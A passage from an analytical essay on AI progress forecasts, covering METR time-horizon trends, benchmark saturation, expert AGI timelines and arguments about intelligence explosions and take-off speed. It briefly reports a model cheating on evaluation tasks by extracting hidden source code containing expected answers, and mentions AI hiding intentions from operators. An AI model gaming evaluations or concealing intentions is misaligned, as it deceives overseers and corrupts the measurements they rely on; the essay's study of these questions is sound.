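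Some of this speed-up comes from the change of tasks. When METR switched to the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend steeper. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which may have inflated the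 growth rate for those years. But growth did not slow afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months.

The doubling times also hold up despite doubts about how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

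### The limits of the task set

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if some of its tasks are ones the model usually fails, and it is running out of such tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. No task would take longer than 30 hours. This shortage is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the estimate is very noisy. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.

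When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated such attempts that it was of little use. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, which included competing to train a small language model quickly and rating a set of conceptual arguments.

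*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, is a new assessment based on METR's tests of public models. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

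### A month of work, then a year

To extrapolate the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target length. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so reaching it from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a work-month | Horizon reaches a work-year |
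|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days (close to the trend since 2019) | April 2028 | April 2030 |

Errors in the starting point matter fairly little, as do errors in estimates of the brain's computing power. The dates in the four-month row would be about five months later if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours, and about ten months earlier if it was 66 hours.

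The required success rate makes a bigger difference. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, responded to the result for Mythos in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objects that reliability is the main weakness of current AI and that a graph of 50% success does not address it. At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. A one-work-month horizon is then about 7.2 doublings away, which postpones it to the summer of 2028 at four months per doubling, or to early 2030 at 207 days. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so a stricter standard delays the work-month horizon but does not prevent it, although nobody has good data on 99% success.

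METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. A program can score them, they involve no colleagues or competitors, and mistakes have severe consequences in few of them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. Its human testers also lacked the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, and such a person might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

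Witkin goes too far, because a flawed measure can still detect a trend if its flaws stay the same from year to year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software tasks to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. A single date for "a month of work" therefore applies to only one kind of work.

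### Benchmark tasks and real tasks

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for their own research work, so readers can check the benchmark against messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used these rates to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already includes an increase to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

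OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could do at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. This is in line with METR's slower estimates, though it covers only two points in time and OpenAI made the measurements itself.

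Naam is right about the level, and reading "12 hours" as a description of office work is badly misleading. But a lower starting point has a limited effect on the date. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a work-month at 80% success takes 9.3 doublings. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach a work-month in early 2036.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and saturated benchmarks

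The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. GPT-6 Astra's score continues that trend without exceeding it.

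Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so fifteen points a year would mean a doubling every four months. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, since both measures draw on the same models and emphasise the same kinds of task. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several metrics, and the three that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields automatically, so companies can train models on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Progress inside companies may also differ from progress in public models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according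 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Scores on some benchmarks have quickly risen to near the maximum. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on a corrected version of the set. OpenAI also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games on which no model scored above 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the test, obtained the 99.9% score with software that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which ARC Prize treats as the fair comparison between companies.

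A saturated benchmark can no longer measure progress, so researchers write harder ones. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores only 12% on a November benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and finance. A model can therefore get a perfect score on one test and still fail at much other work. But the low score is weak evidence of how long the remaining progress will take, since scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 started even lower and models saturated it in little more than a year.

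### What forecasters are forecasting

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the first milestone is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, faster and more cheaply. The project has since revised its dates.

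Metaculus asks two questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system to pass tests that include a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The harder one requires, among other things, a long adversarial Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecast accuracy, published its panel's views in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Under FRI's definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

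| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, original scenario | AI matches the best engineers at coding | March 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, with robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| FRI expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 80% by 2100; median 2050 if it happens by then |

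The FRI date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel gives AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only after that. FRI's superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047 on the same condition.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's beliefs about AI do. In the 2023 edition of the AI Impacts survey, 2,778 researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 edition. Researchers' views are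 evidently not very stable, so their dates deserve wide margins of error.

The 2023 survey also asked AI researchers about an intelligence explosion. The argument they rated was that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A narrow majority gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third called it likely. The researchers therefore treat an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility but are far from agreed that it will happen. Their answers don't indicate when it might happen, because the question was conditional on AI doing nearly all research and development.

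Going by these numbers, most forecasters expect arrival this century. Even FRI's panel, which used a demanding definition and gave the latest dates in the table, puts the probability at 80%. The case for arrival within a few years comes mainly from people who extrapolate time horizons, while most of the surveyed experts expect it to take decades.

### Why some expect a longer wait

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. In his view, a system trained mainly on text lacks the understanding of the physical world that an animal gets from living in it. Benchmarks in programming and mathematics hardly test that understanding. But LeCun believes other designs could reach human-level intelligence, so he disputes the current method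 and the likely date.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He pointed to abilities that AI agents still lacked, such as learning continually after training and using a computer dependably. Computer use has improved since then, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of that skill. The lack of continual learning looks like the more serious gap, because people get better at a job mostly by doing it.

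The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the recent pace can last, and in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum he wrote that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that companies made rapid gains after 2024 by multiplying the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which was easy while that amount was small. Once it makes up a large share of their total computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The extrapolation assumes that inputs keep growing as they have. If the doubling time instead lengthened to two years from the February 2026 starting point, METR's 50% horizon would reach a work-year in late 2040 rather than 2028 or 2030.

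The surveyed experts also have a poor forecasting record. In FRI's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to shift the panel's dates somewhat earlier. How much earlier is unclear, because the experts underestimated benchmark scores, which have improved much faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary work.

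Forecasters who expect rapid progress make mistakes too. The original *AI 2027* scenario predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people several months, and Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that METR's 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, fell well short, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's central estimate.

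## The argument that self-improving AI creates a threshold

Forecasters can extend a trend in time horizons without asking who does the research behind it. So far, people have done most of that research. The threshold claim is that AI systems will eventually take it over. Its proponents often assume that progress will then speed up, which is a separate claim.

### Good's argument and its hidden premise

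Good made the original case in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper often dated to 1965. It opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. With one step added that Good left unstated, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
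2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine would improve on its designer by enough to keep the process going for many generations.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The unstated premise is number 4. Part of it follows from the others. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than any of them, it should be able to design a better machine than they can, and therefore one better than itself. But the argument doesn't establish how much better. Suppose the first machine produces a successor 10% more intelligent, that machine produces one 5% more intelligent, and the percentage gain keeps halving. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would ever be more than about 21% more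 intelligent than the first. If every generation gained 10% instead, the forty-ninth successor would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine.

Good also compared the machine with a single person, but large organisations build today's AI systems. A machine that outperforms every individual researcher might still be a worse designer than a thousand of them working together. This gap is easier to close than the one in premise 4, because a company can run many copies of the machine.

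### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which split it into three premises and gave each a time scale.

| Premise | What will exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | AI at least as intelligent as an average human | Within centuries |
| Extension | AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+") | Within decades of the first |
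| Amplification | AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse ("AI++") | Within decades of AI+ |

Chalmers deliberately chose generous time frames. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. He considered it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it by 2040.

He defends the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it faster. The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses, and making a brain emulation more faithful doesn't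 make it more intelligent. Machine learning is easier to extend, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Companies have relied on machine learning, which makes this premise look stronger now than it did in 2010.

The amplification premise contains an assumption that Good left unstated, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can create a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and that successor can do the same. It is enough for Chalmers's argument if one type of system satisfies the thesis for perhaps a hundred generations.

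"Proportionate" also depends on how one measures intelligence. A tenfold gain on one scale is a gain of one unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the choice of scale can make the thesis true or false. Chalmers accepts this and requires a scale on which the final result would still strike people as far beyond human intelligence. This requirement keeps the conclusion from being trivial but leaves the thesis hard to test.

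Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. If systems that are better at some ability, such as programming, can create systems that are better still, that ability will explode, and others that depend on it will follow. Whether abilities in science or diplomacy would improve along with programming is an open question. If they didn't, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, AI could become extraordinarily good at improving AI software but remain mediocre at much else.

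Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered a symposium of 26 papers about his article. He was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he had named as the most promising place to attack.

### Defeaters

Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. This definition is narrow enough to keep the argument from becoming empty. A nuclear war that ended AI research would count as a defeater, but if no AI could design a better one, that would not count, because the ability itself would be missing.

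Some defeaters are situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money. Others are motivational, because people may not want to build such systems or governments may stop them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not prevent the research, because it would fear that another country would build such systems first.

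The machines might also refuse to build successors. An AI system could conclude that creating a more capable successor was against its own interests, or its designers could have made it unwilling. One system determined to create a successor would be enough to restart the process, but if it was not the first of its kind, others might be able to stop it.

None of this counts against a threshold. A society that had machines capable of taking over AI research and kept them from doing so would have reached the threshold and stopped there. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists ways it might stop, including monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on particular methods.

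### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put the argument as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In this argument, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Before the threshold, people supply nearly all the optimisation power. Once the AI system supplies most of it, optimisation power grows with the system's own intelligence, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes.

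If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it falls as intelligence rises, growth can be faster than exponential. In Bostrom's illustration, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. If recalcitrance rises quickly enough, growth slows even though machines are doing the research. The ratio improves on the proportionality thesis because it separates research effort from the difficulty of the problem, so researchers can look for evidence on each.

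Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last. As AI Impacts summarises his definitions, a fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a slow take-off was unlikely.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the fullest case against these arguments. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He denies that there is good reason to expect AI's intelligence to then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

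He begins by arguing that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that only very strong evidence should persuade anyone of it. Growth that looks explosive often slows down. For example, a model published in 1960 fitted the history of world population well and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

This objection is fair against Bostrom's timescale of months. It has much less force against the threshold, because a machine doesn't need extraordinary growth to do the work of an AI researcher. Chalmers's timescale of "within decades" also needs less evidence than a take-off in days, but his final step, from the best human to something as far above us as we are above mice, is still an enormous claim.

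Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He points out that Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Thorstad seems right on both points.

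#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Research productivity in computer chips also fell, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by adding more people and money.

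This undermines Bostrom's main historical argument. He assumed that computing had improved at a steady rate under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance had been falling. But effort had risen steeply, so recalcitrance had been rising.

The best reply is that automation changes the supply of researchers. The chip industry had to hire each additional engineer, whereas a company can run more copies of an AI system on the same computers as the system becomes more efficient, and every copy can do research. Thorstad is right that a smarter fisherman does not put fish back in the pond, but a fleet that grows with every catch may still bring in more fish each year. Whether research speeds up in this way depends on how fast the supply of AI researchers grows compared with how fast ideas run out, and the principle that ideas get harder to find cannot settle that by itself. The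 objection therefore mainly concerns how far and how fast the process goes. It would count against the threshold itself only if ideas ran out so quickly that the first automated researchers made almost no difference.

#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks throughout AI development. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and a smarter program cannot make all of these thousands of times faster overnight.

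A bottleneck that limited acceleration to tenfold would still allow a decade of progress every year, which is compatible with a very dramatic threshold. But if half the research process could not be sped up at all, AI research could at most double its pace, and people would probably experience the change as a run of good years rather than a break in history. The strength of the objection depends on how much of AI research involves steps that more intelligence cannot speed up.

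Physical limits concern only how far growth can eventually go, so a distant limit would not prevent a threshold. Thorstad observes that the best circuits already use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that packing them more densely takes energy the chip cannot safely absorb. Chalmers, however, sees little reason to think human brains are anywhere near the limits that physics sets on intelligence, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the maximum. Ord similarly notes that, mathematically, growth can follow an explosive curve over a very large range of capability before it flattens.

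#### Intelligence may grow more slowly than hardware

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance grew linearly at best. If this holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

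The result depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR arguably did so the following year with its time horizon. The growth in time horizons still does not support Bostrom's argument, because AI companies were also rapidly increasing their computing power and staff over the same period.

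Like the objection about ideas, this one concerns the pace after the threshold and leaves open whether machines could take over the research. Thorstad makes a strong case that nobody has yet shown that an intelligence explosion would continue for many orders of magnitude. Most of his objections would not apply to a much shorter explosion, in which AI research sped up tenfold for a few years and then slowed. Even that speedup would justify calling the start of automation a threshold.

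### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the original ARC puzzles, questions whether a machine could increase its intelligence by working on itself. In 2017 he argued that the argument for an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation. In his view, it emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together. If the body or environment is missing or doesn't change, improving the brain achieves much less than Good assumed. For example, a person with an exceptional brain who grew up without language or schooling would not become an exceptional scientist.

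This objection challenges the threshold more directly than most of Thorstad's points do, because it denies that improving the machine's design is enough to continue the process. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a kind of superpower that lets its owner reshape the environment. Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human".

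The serious answer in the joke is that an environment can be part of what improves. Human brains hardly changed over the last few thousand years, but people became far more capable by remaking their surroundings. The version of Chalmers's argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence also helps, because an AI system that does AI research needs to get better only at working in its own environment of code, data, computers and experimental results. Chollet's objection then becomes a doubt about how much such a system could learn without factories, laboratories and other people. That is a good reason to doubt that superhuman skill at AI research would immediately become superhuman skill at everything.

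### Would one system pull ahead?

People who accept that there is a threshold disagree about how sharp it would be. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length on their shared blog in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates in American politics.

Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could become able to improve itself and then quickly outrun the rest of the world, before anyone could copy it. Hanson thought this was a poor description of how technology develops. In his view, capable systems are messy and have many parts, which are improved by different groups that trade with and imitate one another. AGI might therefore never be a single product that one team invents at a particular place and time.

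They disagreed mainly about whether designing minds depends on a few deep insights or many small ones. A system that finds a deep insight first could get far ahead, while small insights spread and accumulate everywhere. Yudkowsky later gave more weight to deep insights in general and less to self-improvement in particular. In his reply to Chollet, he called recursive self-improvement only one of several influences on how fast capability grows, and pointed to recent programs that had rapidly improved at Go without redesigning themselves.

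Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. His expectation that no developer would pull far ahead of the others has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken turns holding the longest time horizon in METR's measurements. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once a system can do the research by itself, and two companies that have kept pace with each other until then might not continue to.

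### A slightly worse machine comes first

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived the case for gradual change in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which is easier to build and will affect the world almost as much. Similarly, before there is a system that improves itself very quickly, there will be one that does so more slowly. On this view, earlier systems will already have changed the world a great deal by the time the best one arrives.

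Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which also includes a conversation between them. He accepts that there will always be a precursor but denies that its effect must be proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, there was a pile that was almost self-sustaining, but it was useless as a source of power. A program with 95% of the components of AlphaGo, the Go system that beat the best human players, need not have played 95% as well. An AI that could hide 95% of its intentions from its operators would behave quite differently from one that could hide all of them, because it would expect to get caught.

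Yudkowsky's favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but nothing like 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering. General intelligence arose as a by-product of selection for other things, so usefulness could jump. AI companies, he argues, select for usefulness directly and will take whatever partial gains are available. Yudkowsky responds that this shows only that AI might develop more smoothly than apes did. Humans differ from chimpanzees by a modest number of genes, so he concludes that at least one small change in a mind's design can bring a huge gain in generality, and that AI researchers could stumble on such a change too.

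Christiano seems to have been right about the period since then. AI systems much worse than a human researcher, but still useful, have come first, and AI companies now use them to write code and run experiments. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the last stage of AI development, so what has happened so far can't refute it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

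#### Christiano's test

To make the dispute testable, Christiano defined take-off as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even his slow take-off would be faster than any past growth in world output. Under Bostrom's time-based categories, it would probably count as moderate.

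The test can give a misleading answer about AI itself. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could advance quite steadily and still be too small a part of the economy to affect total output until just before it dominated. A comment under it works through the simplest case, in which AI output can replace human output and the two add together. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year as AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much. In the preceding four years, AI output will have grown from about 1% of human output to 100%, which, with ordinary growth, is enough to double the economy, so takeoff just qualifies as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do, and no four-year doubling has come before it. Takeoff then counts as fast, even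 though AI output grew just as smoothly.

Yudkowsky predicts that the world will fail Christiano's test, but his reasons concern institutions as much as AI. He expects regulators and bureaucracies to keep early systems from having much effect on output. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining delay is administrative. If AI systems gradually took over research while hospitals, builders and courts ignored them, the test would count this as a fast take-off, even if there had been no sudden jump at the threshold. The test therefore combines the claim about a threshold with the claim about spread, and we could not tell from its result which of them was responsible.

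### Full automation of AI research

Good placed the threshold at a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Writers today usually place it lower, at the point where AI systems can do all the work of AI research without people. Such a system would not have to be good at law or poetry, but it would need more than programming skill, because researchers also choose questions, judge whether results are sound, and decide which experiments deserve scarce computing time.

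AI systems were helping with AI research long before this point. Ord mentions one that found better methods of training neural networks in 2016 and another that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. He uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from cases where people still do nearly everything to cases where AI does everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's account of the same progression, in which early coding tools speed up research a little and later, near-human systems speed it up many times over.

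Partial automation would speed up research gradually, but not evenly. Suppose that AI does some of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. When AI does half, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. No single task marks a threshold, but the last few tasks make far more difference than the first few dozen. The arithmetic is the same as in Thorstad's example of the slow tenth of an algorithm, and it partly supports both sides of the dispute. Christiano can point to years of increasingly useful systems, but most of the increase in research speed would still come near the end.

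In practice the slope would be less steep, because researchers also wait for experiments. If running experiments on computers takes a quarter of the time between advances, and AI cannot shorten that wait, then automating everything people do makes progress at most four times as fast.

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. A company that replaces a thousand researchers with AI systems that do the same work at the same speed will progress at the old rate. If the systems then become 10% more productive, the company has the equivalent of 1,100 researchers. If each further improvement of the same size requires 5% more work than the one before, each will take slightly less time than the last. But if each requires 15% more work, each will take about 4.5% longer, and progress will slow down even though AI systems do all the research.

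## The mathematics of take-off

Once AI systems do the research themselves, better systems supply more research, but each further improvement also takes more research to find. One equation can represent both effects:

dA/dt = kA^p

A measures how capable or efficient AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly that speed depends on A. Doubling A doubles the speed if p is 1, more than doubles it if p is above 1, and less than doubles it if p is below 1.

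Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. When p is 1, the solution is A = e^t. For every other value of p, it is A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)).

| Time | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 years | 30 | 134 | 312.5 million |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

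All three curves start with the same growth rate. At p = 1 that rate stays constant, so A grows exponentially. At p = 0.8 it falls by almost half in four years, although A still rises without limit. At p = 1.2 the growth rate rises fivefold in four years, and the curve reaches a finite-time singularity a year later.

The singularity comes 1/((p − 1)k) years from the start, so its date depends heavily on how far p is above 1. With k = 1, it would come after one year if p were 2 and after fifty if p were 1.02. A growth exponent barely above 1 could therefore allow decades of fairly ordinary growth before the singularity. After the first year, the three curves in the table are so close together that rough measurements could hardly distinguish them.

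### Deriving the exponent for AI research

To find out what determines p, Ord starts from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice people duplicate each other's work and spend time on coordination, so λ may be lower. At λ = 0.5, a company would have to quadruple its research staff to make progress twice as fast.

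The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, a problem Thorstad compares to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. If β were 0, a fixed workforce would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β were 1, it would add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above 0. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

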